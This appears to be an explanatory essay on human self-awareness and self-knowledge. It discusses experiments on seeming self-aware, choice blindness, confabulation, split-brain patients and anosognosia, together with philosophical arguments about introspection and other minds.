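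A correlation of exactly zero is also surprising given her definitions, since her internal kind includes seeing one's own impact on others. People who see their impact clearly should be at least slightly better at knowing what others think of them. Perhaps the internal score measures how sure people feel about themselves, which may be unrelated to whether they are right. DaSilveira and colleagues similarly found that reflection and insight were almost unrelated, although both of those scores came from self-reports.

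It is entirely believable that people often have one kind of self-awareness without the other, as Colin does, since a person can be clear about his ambitions without knowing that he interrupts people. Vazire's study is better evidence for this than Eurich's correlation, because Vazire checked people's judgements against what they did.

### How accurate a person has to be

If social self-awareness required complete accuracy, nobody would have it. People know little about what any one person thinks of them, and after a pleasant chat they underestimate how much the other person liked them. This is not entirely their fault. Kenny and DePaulo note that people are reluctant to give each other bad news, and are shy even about saying what they admire in each other. A reasonable standard can't require people to know opinions that others take care to hide.

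Seniority can make the problem worse. Eurich cites a study of more than 3,600 leaders in which senior leaders overrated their skills, relative to how others saw them, more than junior leaders did. She argues that fewer people are in a position to correct a senior leader, and that those who could are afraid to. If Colin becomes head of his department, his colleagues may start hiding their annoyance from him.

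A more reasonable standard would require the colleague to have a roughly correct idea of his usual effect on people, without knowing everyone's private opinion. He would also need to notice and adjust when someone gives a clear sign, such as falling silent in the middle of a sentence or saying "let me finish". It would be fair to allow him some mistakes with strangers and with people who hide their reactions.

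Most adults probably meet this standard most of the time, though nobody has measured it in this form. Marta meets it, while Colin fails to when he interrupts people. He may still meet it in other ways, such as noticing at once if a joke upset someone. Saying what a person is unaware of is more informative than saying he lacks self-awareness altogether.

Even this standard would leave out some people who know themselves well. Some autistic people, for example, find other people's signals hard to read but may have an excellent understanding of their own feelings and values. The standard also depends on where a person is. A woman whose conversational timing is perfect in Helsinki may interrupt everybody, or never get a chance to speak, during her first month in Naples. She is as reflective as she was at home, but she doesn't yet know what the signals mean.

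Someone like her or Colin can ask other people how they come across. Eurich recommends the "dinner of truth", an exercise that Josh Misner, a communications professor, sets his students. A person invites a friend to dinner and asks which of his habits annoys her most. He asks for examples and doesn't defend himself. Suppose Colin takes Marta to dinner, and she tells him that he interrupts people. He is appalled and writes three pages about it that night. He now has a true belief about his effect on others, but he learned it from her rather than by noticing it himself. He may still interrupt the man with the stammer in the next meeting.

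## A poor listener admits it: seeming self-aware to others

Suppose Colin interrupts the man with the stammer again a week after the dinner, catches Marta's eye and says, "I know, I always do this." Everyone in the room has now heard him admit the habit, but it isn't obvious that they should think better of him, since a colleague who interrupts without realising it is at least not doing it on purpose.

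*Ignorance can be trustworthy* (Wald and Chaudhry, 2024) reports six experiments, with 4,707 people in all, on how observers react to someone who seems to know how he comes across. Wald and Chaudhry predicted that a person's conduct would look more deliberate if he seemed self-aware, so observers would trust a kind person more if he seemed to know he was kind, and a rude person less if he seemed to know he was rude. Wald's doctoral dissertation, *Knowing Thyself* (2023), gives the details of the experiments.

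### Three minutes with a bad listener

In the laboratory experiment, visitors to a behavioural science museum in Chicago had three minutes to tell another participant about a challenge they had faced. The other participant was really a research assistant playing a part. With some visitors the actor made eye contact, looked sympathetic and asked questions. With others the actor seemed bored and asked nothing. (When 15 visitors began telling truly painful stories, the actors who were supposed to listen badly gave up the act and listened properly.)

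Afterwards the visitor rated the actor's listening from 1 to 7 while the actor, in the same room, wrote down a guess at the rating. An experimenter then showed the visitor the guess, which was always 2 or 6, depending on the group to which the researchers had assigned the visitor. A guess of 2 made a bad listener seem aware of how the listening had come across, while a guess of 6 made them seem unaware. For a good listener, the reverse was true.

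Visitors then rated the actor's trustworthiness on a scale from −3 to 3. Good listeners averaged 1.54 if they seemed to know they had listened well and 1.30 if they did not. Bad listeners averaged 0.32 if they seemed to know they had listened badly and 0.58 if they did not. So visitors trusted bad listeners slightly less for seeming self-aware, as Wald and Chaudhry had predicted, but they cared much more about whether the actor had listened.

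Neither gap was statistically significant on its own. The interaction, a difference in how seeming self-aware affected trust in good listeners and in bad ones, was narrowly significant, with a p-value of 0.042. If there were no real interaction, chance would produce one at least this strong about four times in a hundred.

The experiment was also too small to reliably detect an effect of the size it found. According to *Supplemental Material for “Ignorance can be Trustworthy”*, a sample of 396 people was enough for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an interaction that explained about 2 per cent of the variation in trust, but the interaction found explained 1.1 per cent. Small experiments that detect weak effects tend to overestimate them, so the true effect in a live conversation may be even smaller.

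Nearly three in ten visitors gave the listening a neutral rating or one that contradicted the part the actor was playing. If a visitor thought the bad listener had done well, a guess of 6 would have looked accurate to her. Wald repeated the analysis without these people and found a somewhat stronger interaction. However, this selected people by their reactions, so the remaining groups may have differed in other ways too.

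Visitors then played what they believed was a trust game with the actor. Each had 50 points, exchangeable for prizes, and could send any number of them to the actor. The points would triple on the way, and the actor would decide how many to send back, so sending points meant trusting the actor to return some. Visitors sent more to good listeners than to bad ones. Seeming self-aware made no reliable difference to how many points they sent, but it did affect the share they expected back. They expected 41 per cent from a bad listener who seemed to know it and 46 per cent from one who did not. They expected 52 per cent from a good listener who seemed to know it and 46 per cent from one who did not. The actor never returned any points, because the researchers explained the deception and gave every visitor the same bonus.

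The experiment only partly supports Wald and Chaudhry's explanation. Good listeners struck visitors as more deliberate when they seemed to know they were good listeners. Bad listeners struck visitors as about equally deliberate whether they seemed to know they were bad listeners (3.51 out of 7) or not (3.62).

#### What the actor knew

The actors knew what they were doing in every version of the experiment. A bad listener who wrote 6 was following instructions to listen badly, and knew it just as well as one who wrote 2. So the visitors were responding to a sign of self-awareness, the number on the sheet of paper, rather than to a difference in self-awareness itself.

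Wald and Chaudhry designed the experiment this way so that nothing else about the actor would change. Their results therefore concern seeming self-aware, and show nothing about how people who really are self-aware behave. A socially anxious person, for example, might also write a 2 without having noticed anything, because they expect low ratings from everyone.

If being self-aware just meant seeming self-aware to others, anyone who had learned to say "I know, I'm terrible" would qualify. The definition would also exclude people who know exactly how they came across but don't say so, such as a woman who can tell she has bored the whole table but is too proud to mention it.

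### Rude, and knows it

In the other five experiments, nobody met the person they were judging. In one, 399 people read about a co-worker called Taylor, who was either friendly or unfriendly to them and had scored either 90 or 10 out of 100 on an office test of social self-awareness. On the same scale from −3 to 3, they trusted the friendly Taylor more when the score was high (1.80) than when it was low (1.29), but trusted the unfriendly Taylor less when the score was high (−1.44) than when it was low (−1.09). Unlike in the laboratory, people thought the unfriendly Taylor was being much more deliberate if Taylor had the high score.

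In another experiment, Wald and Chaudhry asked 307 people, most of them museum visitors and some business students, to think of a real colleague who had been rude to them. Half thought of someone who seemed to know they were being rude, and half of someone who did not. Average trust was −1.20 for colleagues who seemed to know and −0.43 for those who did not, a much larger gap than in the laboratory. But these were different colleagues, and those who seemed to know may also have done worse things. If so, people may have distrusted them more for what they did than for knowing it.

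The last three experiments varied the circumstances of the bad behaviour. In one, 1,202 people read about someone called Taylor who had dominated a discussion, been unsympathetic about a lost job or been ungrateful for a present. They also read that a medical procedure on Taylor's brain had made this behaviour either easy or hard to change. When someone pointed the behaviour out, Taylor replied either "Yeah, I know I was" or "Oh, I was? I didn't realize that." People trusted Taylor 0.58 points less after the first reply, but the gap shrank to 0.25 when the behaviour was hard to change.

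A less peculiar version, with 1,603 people, described a stranger who blocked their view of an outdoor play or took up part of their seat on a plane. Some of these strangers could easily have stopped, for example by sitting down, while others could do little about it because they were very tall or very broad. When the stranger seemed to know he was a nuisance, trust in him fell by 1.45 points if he could easily have stopped, and still by 0.93 points if he couldn't.

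In the final experiment, 800 people read about a co-worker who was slacking off. They trusted the co-worker less if the co-worker knew about the slacking than if they didn't. The difference was 0.78 points when the two were working on the same project and would share the consequences, and 0.37 points when they were working on separate projects. This experiment, too, was slightly too small to detect such an interaction reliably.

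Together, the experiments are good evidence that people judge a rude person more harshly if he seems to know he is rude. The evidence is strongest for people in stories, where readers learn from a single sentence whether Taylor knew. The effect was weak in real conversation, where there is much else to notice. In a separate online experiment, Alarcon and Jessup found that a partner's apparent self-awareness affected how honest and kind people expected the partner to be before they began a task together. But once the partner had behaved well or badly, self-awareness did not change the effect of that behaviour.

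Wald and Chaudhry asked 51 museum visitors to think of a situation in which somebody's social self-awareness had stood out. Of those who remembered a real one, 64 per cent described someone who had little of it, including a teacher who sang "Wind Beneath My Wings" to colleagues who were waiting for a meeting to end. Saying that the teacher or the dinner guest "has no self-awareness" sounds like a criticism, but the experiments suggest that it is kinder than the main alternative, which is that they know and don't care.

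### Admitting a fault instead of mending it

People do sometimes gain by admitting a fault. In ten other experiments, Wald studied people boasting about something their listeners had reason to doubt. Listeners thought better of a speaker who began with something like "I'm not that good at writing, but..." than of one who simply boasted, partly because the speaker seemed more self-aware. Such an opening didn't help speakers whom listeners already respected, and sometimes hurt them. Admitting that the boast itself might be obnoxious or irritating tended to backfire for everyone.

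In Chicago Booth Review's podcast *Is Self-Awareness Always a Good Thing?* (2025), Chaudhry says the difference depends on whom the fault hurts. Someone who admits to being a bad dancer may be charming, because his dancing hurts nobody. Someone who admits to not listening has hurt the person he is talking to. She also thinks that people react well when someone admits to a past fault and is trying to correct it, but badly when he knew about it at the time and carried on. Colin's "I know, I always do this" could be either kind of admission, and his colleagues can judge which by whether he tries to listen in the next meeting.

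Chaudhry concludes that a person who has behaved badly would do better to seem unaware of it, even if he has to pretend. She and Wald also suggest that defence lawyers could present evidence that a client lacks self-awareness, as Chicago Booth Review's *How Not to Make Friends and Influence People* (2025) reports. If people follow this advice, seeming unaware will become less reliable evidence that someone is unaware.

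Literary critics have complained about the opposite tactic, in which a writer or character admits a fault and then does nothing about it. Katy Waldman called this the "reflexivity trap" in a 2020 *New Yorker* essay on self-awareness in fiction, and wrote that it "casts self-awareness as a finish line, not a starting point" (quoted in RealClearBooks' *The Limits of the Viral Book Review*, 2020). The novelist and critic Lauren Oyler, quoted in The New Republic, said many novels of the time featured writers who are "wildly self-conscious" about writing and what it says about their souls. A narrator of this kind might confess that he is privileged and selfish, and expect the confession to count in his favour.

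Chaudhry's distinction may explain why it often does. A selfish narrator doesn't harm the reader, so the reader can enjoy his candour, as people enjoy the bad dancer's. His girlfriend in the novel might react more like the people who had to work on a project with the slacker.

A reviewer in Public Books agrees that self-awareness may be only a small step towards becoming a better person, but objects that critics tend to treat it as a personality trait that characters have too much or too little of. Waldman's point still holds, because a man who says he is selfish may be right about himself, and so meet a strict definition of self-awareness, without becoming any less selfish.

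### How anyone can tell

The museum visitors had only the actor's behaviour and a number on a sheet of paper, and for about half of them the number misrepresented what the actor knew. All evidence about another person's mind is of this kind. The British philosopher A. J. Ayer wrote that even "telepathy is no better than the telephone", because if I had your experiences they would then be mine.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* distinguishes the everyday doubt about whether a particular person is deceiving us or knows what he is doing from the philosophical doubt about whether anybody else has thoughts and feelings at all. The experiment raises only the everyday doubt, and philosophers' answers, which have mostly addressed the philosophical one, do not always help with it.

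The traditional answer is the argument from analogy. The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill observed that in his own case, certain states of his body led to feelings, and the feelings led to "acts, and outward signs". Since other people have similar bodies and show the same outward signs, he concluded that they probably have the same feelings in between.

A museum visitor could reason about self-awareness in the same way. When she guesses that she will get a low mark for listening, it is because she noticed her attention wandering. The actor has just guessed a low mark, so she could infer that the actor probably noticed their own attention wandering too.

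Probably the most serious objection is that this generalises from a single case, my own, which is weak evidence about everyone else. Ayer replied that he had observed many links between his own feelings and behaviour, but these all come from one person. The philosopher Alec Hyslop gave a better reply, which is that similar causes have similar effects. If certain states of my body cause my feelings, similar states in other human bodies should cause similar feelings, and one well-understood case is enough to show this.

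Hyslop's reply makes it reasonable to believe that other people feel pain and can think about themselves. The analogy gives the visitor much weaker support for a belief about what one person noticed on a particular afternoon, because people differ greatly in how much they notice about themselves. For example, Marta would be wrong about Colin if she assumed that anyone who talks over a colleague must notice it because she would.

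Many philosophers now prefer to say that other minds are the best explanation of what other people do, much as electrons are the best explanation of what physicists observe. This avoids relying on a single case. But it still would not have protected the visitors from error, because the most natural explanation of a 6 from a bad listener was that he thought he had listened well, and that explanation was false.

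#### Strawson's reply

The British philosopher P. F. Strawson thought that the argument from analogy starts in the wrong place. It assumes that I first learn to call myself sad or in pain and only then ask whether the words apply to anyone else. In *Individuals* (1959), he argued that nobody could do the first without being prepared to do the second. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Topics in Philosophy of Mind* (2003), a set of course notes, lays out his argument in steps:

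1. If I can ascribe experiences to myself, I can ascribe them to others.
2. To ascribe experiences to others, I must be able to pick those others out.
3. I could not pick them out if they were pure minds without bodies.

So if I can ascribe experiences to myself at all, other people cannot be pure minds. Strawson concluded that our basic idea is of a person, a single thing that can be both six feet tall and depressed.

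Strawson added that for at least some mental words, the way we tell that they apply to others must be a "logically adequate" criterion. A criterion here is a kind of evidence, not a requirement in a word's definition. People had to discover that a falling barometer is a sign of rain. According to Strawson, nobody discovers in this way that people who groan and clutch an injured leg are usually in pain. Anyone who did not see why groaning counts in favour of pain would not fully understand the word "pain". A person says that she is in pain without watching her own behaviour, but the word means the same whether she applies it to herself or to others.

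If "self-aware" is also a word of this kind, the visitor does not need to reason from her own mind to the actor's. Wincing at one's own remark, apologising before anyone complains and slowing down for a man with a stammer are part of what we mean by noticing one's effect on others. Someone who saw all this and still asked why we should call the person self-aware would not have understood the term.

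The strongest objection is that a concept can have rules for its use and still apply to nobody. People once had agreed ways of telling who was a witch, and there were no witches. Strawson's first step shows at most that I must be prepared to call other people self-aware, which is much weaker than it sounds, according to the MIT notes. To conclude that other people are self-aware, he needs the claim that behaviour is more than a sign of self-awareness. Some philosophers suspect that this claim reduces the mind to behaviour. The actors also make the claim look doubtful, since they behaved exactly as an oblivious person would while knowing how they had listened.

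The philosophers John McDowell and Crispin Wright also rely on criteria, but they answer the problem of pretence differently. McDowell holds that a person who is pretending only seems to meet the criterion, and that when nobody is pretending, we can simply see what another person feels. This protects the idea that behaviour can reveal a mind, but a visitor facing an actor could not tell which situation she was in. Wright holds that when someone meets the criteria for pain, it is reasonable to say they are in pain if we know of nothing that counts against it, though we may have to take it back later. This fits the museum better, because it was reasonable for the visitors to think the bad listener oblivious until the researchers told them about the act. Wright admits that his view does not fully answer the sceptic.

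On Wright's view, Colin's colleagues may take him at his word when he says he knows he interrupts. They would have better evidence if he let the man with the stammer finish his sentences for a month. But he might do that without thinking about how he affects anyone if the head of the department had started making people take turns.

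## A man defends a choice he did not make: explaining oneself without knowing

Suppose Colin does stop interrupting, and Marta asks him why. He says that what she told him at dinner made him want to listen better. If the real cause is the new rule about taking turns, he is wrong about himself, though he is sincere and has thought about the question. Nobody in the office can check, because they can't rerun the month without the rule. Researchers at Lund University in Sweden found a way to check such explanations. They let people make a choice, secretly swapped the option they had chosen for one they had rejected, and asked them to explain their choice.

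### The wrong photograph

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces. Participants pointed to the face in each pair that they found more attractive. The experimenter then laid the photographs face down and slid the chosen one across the table. For six of the pairs, he asked the participant to pick it up and say why they had chosen it. In three of those six, the experimenter had hidden a second card behind each photograph and used a conjuring trick to hand over the face the participant had rejected a few seconds earlier.

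Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps, or 13 per cent, at the time. Afterwards the researchers explained the trick and let anyone who thought they had noticed something pick out the swapped photographs. Including these, people detected no more than 26 per cent. Those who could take as long as they liked over each choice noticed more swaps than those who had two or five seconds, but whether the two faces looked alike made no difference.

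Most people explained the choice they had not made. Some praised a feature that only the rejected woman had. One person pointed to a blonde woman and then gave dark hair as the reason. This is confabulation, a sincere but false account of one's own reasons. A few gave a reason that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile, while holding a photograph of a solemn face. Many gave a reason that would have fitted either woman, such as a nice face.

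Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found no difference between the two kinds in emotion, detail or certainty. Johansson and colleagues suggested that, on a radical reading, this casts doubt on ordinary explanations too, since people may make those up in the same way. The ratings alone don't establish that, because a witness who remembers what happened can sound just as sure as one who is sincerely mistaken. They do show that confidence and detail are poor signs that an explanation is true.

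The researchers also described the experiment as a hypothetical to the people who had noticed nothing, and asked whether they would spot such a swap. Of these, 84 per cent said they would, though they had failed to do so minutes earlier.

### Did they really not notice?

The Lund team and other researchers have since produced choice blindness with sounds, textures, tastes and smells, and with people's moral opinions and voting intentions. How often people notice the swaps varies a good deal. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 people detected about 34 per cent of swaps between neutral faces but 18 per cent of swaps between sad ones. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents pointed out roughly one swap in ten, but detected more than half when asked afterwards.

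That last result suggests that some people notice and keep quiet. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues tested this in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025). They showed 41 people pairs of colour photographs on a computer and swapped the chosen picture in eight trials out of thirty. Participants reported 56 per cent of the swaps at the time. Afterwards, when they looked through all the pairs, they correctly picked out 84 per cent. The ten people who had said nothing during the experiment did as well on this memory test as the others. Nine of the ten had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing the pictures they were shown. One participant exclaimed that they had not chosen the picture, and then explained why it was the better one.

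People who knowingly invent reasons to help the experimenter are not confabulating, because they are not sincere. They know what they chose, so their answers are not evidence that they lack self-knowledge.

Grassi and colleagues then ran the experiment with 23 people and black-and-white faces, which is much closer to the Lund version. The result was less clear. Participants reported 60 per cent of the swaps, but later picked out only 20 of the 68 they had not reported. Their pupils widened at the swapped faces whether or not they said anything, as pupils tend to when people are surprised. Grassi and colleagues take this as a sign that participants had noticed, but it could also be a sign of surprise that never became a conscious thought.

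There is also evidence that people were not merely being polite. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that interviews after the 2005 experiment confirmed that people had not simply been afraid to speak up. In a thesis from the same university, Vogel found that people still missed false feedback about their choices even when told to look for it, although Johansson and colleagues had expected most people to spot the swaps immediately if asked to watch for them.

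Choice blindness therefore seems to be real for faces that are easy to forget, but much rarer than the 13 per cent figure suggests for pictures that people can remember. Some people may also have changed their minds. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) describes earlier studies in which people's preferences moved towards the option the experimenter had substituted. A man who holds the second photograph may come to like it. If so, he is right about which face he now prefers, but he doesn't know that his preference has changed, or that a conjuring trick changed it.

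### Four identical pairs of stockings

The Lund researchers were following up an article from 1977. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), Hall, Johansson and colleagues write that the 1977 article is perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness research, but that nobody had built a programme of experiments on it.

The American psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. In their best-known experiment, presented as a consumer survey in a shop, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When the interviewer asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned the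 position of the stockings. When he asked directly whether position could have affected their choice, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance that suggested they thought he was mad.

Nisbett and Wilson had found this effect by accident, after failing to influence people with the smell of the garments. They suggested that shoppers may habitually hold off on the first things they see in favour of later ones.

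If people don't observe the causes of their choices, their explanations must come from somewhere else. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people rely on general theories about what makes someone like or choose a thing, and name a cause if it sounds plausible. Another of their experiments supports this. They gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some students read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moving they found the passage, but 86 per cent of those who had read the description said it had made the passage more moving. Students who had not read it predicted much the same, so the first group's reports about their own feelings were no more accurate than the second group's guesses.

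This explains why people are often right about themselves. A woman who says she is cross because someone shouted at her is probably correct, but a stranger could have worked that out too.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had deliberately picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a more basic objection, that sceptical readings of the stocking experiment confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. A shopper might know that she felt each pair in turn, hesitated, and settled on the last. She would then know how she decided, but not why the last pair seemed best. Finding that out would require comparing many shoppers.

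This is a fair objection to the conclusion that people know nothing about how they choose, but accepting it means conceding a lot. When people ask "Why did you take that job?", they usually want to know the cause.

### A shovel for the chicken shed

Some of the most striking confabulations come from people whose surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres connecting the brain's two halves, to control severe epilepsy. In most people the left half produces speech. It receives what the eyes see on the right, while the right half receives what they see on the left and has most of the control over the left hand.

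In the 1970s the American neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested a teenage patient known as P.S. They flashed a picture of a chicken's claw on his right, which reached the left half of his brain, and a snowy scene on his left, which reached the right half. Then they asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel. When they asked why, he didn't say that he didn't know, but answered at once that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The left half of his brain, which produced this answer, had not received the picture of the snow. Gazzaniga came to believe that a system in the left half of everyone's brain constantly produces explanations of this sort, and called it the interpreter.

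Textbooks often present such patients as having two separate minds, but more recent experiments have made this less certain. In 2017 Yair Pinto and his colleagues reported on two patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut. The patients could tell that something had appeared, and roughly where, anywhere they could see, whether they answered aloud or with either hand. On the textbook account, they should have been able to speak only about things on the right, and to respond with the left hand only to things on the left. They still could not compare two pictures on opposite sides. Pinto concluded that the surgery had divided their perception but not their consciousness. Gazzaniga and others replied that one half of the brain may pick up hints from the other, for example by feeling the eyes or head move.

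A 2025 brain-imaging study found that how much the surgeon cuts matters greatly. In patients who kept about a centimetre of the bundle, activity in the two halves of the brain was still coordinated almost normally.

P.S. was still wrong about why he chose the shovel, but this work affects what his mistake means. If he had two minds, one was explaining what the other had done, which ordinary people never have to do. If he had one, he acted on something he had seen but could not put into words, then sincerely gave a wrong reason, which would make him more like the shoppers with the stockings.

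### Interpreting oneself

The philosopher Peter Carruthers has built a general theory on findings like these. He thinks people have one ability for working out what anyone is thinking, which evolved for understanding others and which they also use on themselves. It works only on what a person can sense, including sights, sounds, bodily feelings, mental images and the words that run through one's head. In his view, people infer their own beliefs and decisions from this evidence and never observe them. They do this so quickly that they don't notice.

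For example, the words "I should leave" might go through a woman's mind at a party. She is directly aware of the words, but according to Carruthers she has to interpret them to know whether she has decided to go, is worrying about the time, or has remembered a line from a film. She will usually be right, and more often than her husband would be, because he can't hear the words. If the evidence misleads her, she will be wrong but feel just as sure, as P.S. did.

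Georges Rey replies in *We Are Not All 'Self-Blind'* with a modest defence of introspection, the ability to learn about one's own current mental states without watching one's behaviour. It is hard to choose between the two views because Carruthers, like Rey, expects people to know themselves better than others do. Confabulation shows that people sometimes interpret themselves without noticing, but it cannot show that they always do. A person might know most of her thoughts directly and guess only when she doesn't.

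Carruthers allows that people have direct access to what they sense and feel, but the American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that they are reliable even about this. In a 2008 paper, he argued that people make large mistakes about their current conscious experience, even when they attend to it carefully. One of his examples is that many people think they see a broad scene clearly, with some blurring at the edges. If they stare straight ahead and slowly bring a playing card in from the side, it has to come surprisingly close to the centre before they can make out its suit and number.

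The card shows how little the eyes take in, but the whole scene may still seem clear to a person whose eyes pick up only a small part of it. People who try the test often change their minds about how things seemed, though, so they must have been wrong either before or after. Other questions are just as hard. People who picture the front of their own house are often unsure whether the image includes all the windows at once.

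Schwitzgebel chose difficult cases, and he accepts that people may rarely go badly wrong about a sharp pain or a bright colour they are looking straight at. His argument works best against the idea that nobody can be mistaken about how things seem to them, and it gives someone who says her tooth hurts no reason to doubt it.

### Asking better questions

People might also explain themselves badly because of how researchers question them. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the Lund experiment with 30 students and three swaps each. After one of the swaps, they handed the student the photograph face down and interviewed him about his choice for 17 to 45 minutes before letting him look at it. The interviewer asked him to return in his mind to the moment of choosing and describe what happened, such as which face he had looked at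 first and what he did next. She never asked why he had chosen that face, and whenever he started to justify himself, she brought him back to that moment.

After these interviews, students detected 80 per cent of the swaps, compared with 33 per cent when they were only asked to give their reasons. They also described how they had chosen, and one said he had imagined how the woman would react if he greeted her.

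The comparison has some weaknesses. The interviewer had made the swap herself, so she knew which face the student had picked, although the researchers could check from transcripts that she had not described it. The interviewed students also spent at least a quarter of an hour recalling the face, which alone should help them notice a wrong photograph. Most importantly, detecting a swap shows that a student remembers *which* face he chose, but the experiment does not test whether his account of how he chose it is right.

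Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested people's accounts of how they choose. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes that differed in nine ways, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic, and then said how much each feature had counted. The researchers compared these answers with how much each feature had counted as estimated from the choices. For the average participant, the correlation was 0.80. It was 0.86 in a second version with new pairs, and 0.57 with films instead of homes. The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, and their average guess was 0.44.

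To test whether people were just working this out from their own choices, Morris and colleagues showed other participants all of one person's choices and paid them for saying accurately how that person had decided. These observers did clearly worse than the choosers, even though the choosers were not paid for accuracy. Nisbett and Wilson's theory does not predict this, since the observers had the same general ideas about what people want in a home. Carruthers could answer that the choosers had extra evidence to interpret, such as words that went through their heads.

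Participants knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they chose, and they could see the features in front of them. So their success does not contradict the failure of the people in the shop. Someone can know that she cared more about the kitchen than the traffic without knowing that she favours whichever home comes second.

People also seem to judge fairly well how likely they are to be right. Morris and colleagues cite several studies in which people's confidence in their choices often matched how good the choices were. In the experiments by Grassi and colleagues, participants were more likely to object to a swap if they had been confident in their original choice. This need not involve looking inward, since a person could judge her confidence from how long she hesitated, as an observer with a stopwatch might. Whatever the method, her confidence contains information about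 herself that the confident tone of a confabulated reason apparently lacks.

### Could a rational person be blind to her own beliefs?

The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker argued that there is a limit to how wrong a rational person could be about herself. He imagined a "self-blind" person, who is as intelligent as anyone else and understands words such as "pain" and "belief", but cannot learn of her own pains and beliefs by introspection. He thought no such person could exist.

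His argument about pain resembles Perry's point about the torn sack of sugar. A rational woman in pain takes an aspirin because she believes she is in pain and wants the pain to stop. Without that belief, taking the aspirin would make no sense.

Shoemaker's argument about beliefs starts from the fact that rational people revise them. Suppose a woman believes that her train leaves at ten past nine, then sees a timetable that says twenty-five past, so she goes to the ticket office to ask. Shoemaker argues that this makes sense only if she knows that she believes one thing and has evidence for another. One objection, discussed in MIT OpenCourseWare's notes on the argument, is that a mind might remove its inconsistencies automatically, without knowing about them. The notes' reply on Shoemaker's behalf is that this would not explain deliberate steps such as going to ask.

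Shoemaker's second argument, which other MIT OpenCourseWare notes describe as his main one, concerns a supposedly self-blind man called George. George is rational, so he can see that it would be absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." He can also see that if he is ready to say it is raining, he should answer yes when asked whether he believes it. He would therefore talk and act just like a person who knows his own beliefs. Shoemaker concluded that there is no good reason to call him self-blind.

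The philosopher Hilary Kornblith objects that rationality requires much less than this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he points out that animals that never reflect on their beliefs still revise them when the evidence changes. A dog that runs to the door at the sound of a car, then finds the neighbour there and lies down again, has corrected a mistake without thinking about what it believed. Kornblith also questions how reflection could help, since adding beliefs about one's beliefs won't make them respond to reasons if they don't already.

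Defenders of Shoemaker reply that he meant only cases in which someone sets out to investigate what to believe. This seems right, but it narrows his conclusion, which then covers the woman at the ticket office but not the many beliefs that people pick up and drop without noticing. The students in Nisbett and Wilson's article who changed their opinions about school busing after a discussion, and then "remembered" having always held the new ones, were rational enough. They knew what they believed now, but not that they had believed the opposite a week or two before.

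Amy Kind makes a different objection in *Shoemaker, Self-Blindness and Moore's Paradox* (2003). She argues that Shoemaker confuses knowing one's own mind with knowing it by introspection. George might know what he believes by some other means. If she is right, Shoemaker's argument does not count against Carruthers's view, because Carruthers agrees that people usually know what they believe and disagrees only about how they know it.

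Despite his pessimism, Schwitzgebel has wondered why there seem to be no clear cases of self-blindness. If introspection could fail completely, as sight can, we would expect a few.

### Causes, reasons and present thoughts

The experiments give people good reason to doubt their own explanations of why they did something, especially when the cause is one they would not think of, such as an item's position on a table or a picture they could not report seeing. If self-awareness required knowing the causes of one's choices, nobody would have it in full, but most people would have some, because the obvious cause is often the right one and they can usually say what they were considering.

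Other kinds of self-knowledge are much more reliable. The man holding the wrong photograph has no trouble with first-person thought, since he knows he is the one being asked. He probably also knows he finds the woman in the photograph attractive, and would know if his head ached. Only a few things about current experience, such as how much of a scene looks clear, seem as easy to get wrong as one's reasons.

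Colin is therefore the best person to say whether he still gets impatient in meetings. He can also say what he remembers thinking about why he stopped interrupting, but Marta may guess the cause as well as he can. The head of the department could find out whether the rule was the cause by dropping it for a month.

Someone who confabulates about a photograph can usually see the mistake when shown both photographs. After some strokes, though, a patient keeps saying that her arm works while it lies motionless beside her.

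## A paralysed patient says her arm works: self-awareness as doctors measure it

Mrs M., a 76-year-old Californian, had a stroke that paralysed her left side. *The Brain That Misplaced Its Body* (Shreeve, 1995) describes how the neuroscientist Vilayanur Ramachandran questioned her a few days later. She knew she was in hospital, what day it was and that her daughter had brought her in, but she also said she could use both hands. When Ramachandran asked her to point at a student with her right hand, she did. When he asked her to do it with her left, the hand didn't move. He asked why, and after hesitating she said she hadn't wanted to.

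A few minutes later she noticed the hand in her lap and asked whose it was. She was certain it wasn't hers and decided it was her son's, though he was miles away.

The French neurologist Joseph Babinski used the word "anosognosia" in 1914 for this unawareness of paralysis. Doctors now also use it when brain damage leaves patients unaware of other illnesses or disabilities, such as blindness or memory loss. Mrs M. readily gave a false reason for not pointing, much as the split-brain patient P.S. did for choosing the shovel, but everyone else in the room could see that she was wrong.

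Ramachandran wondered whether such patients secretly knew they were paralysed. He offered Mrs M. and two others a choice between a small box of sweets for a one-handed task, such as stacking blocks, and a large box for a two-handed one, such as tying a bow. They chose the two-handed task in 15 of 16 trials. They fumbled with it, then said nothing or made an excuse such as arthritis, and failing did not discourage them from choosing it again. Two patients with the same paralysis but no anosognosia chose the one-handed task without hesitation.

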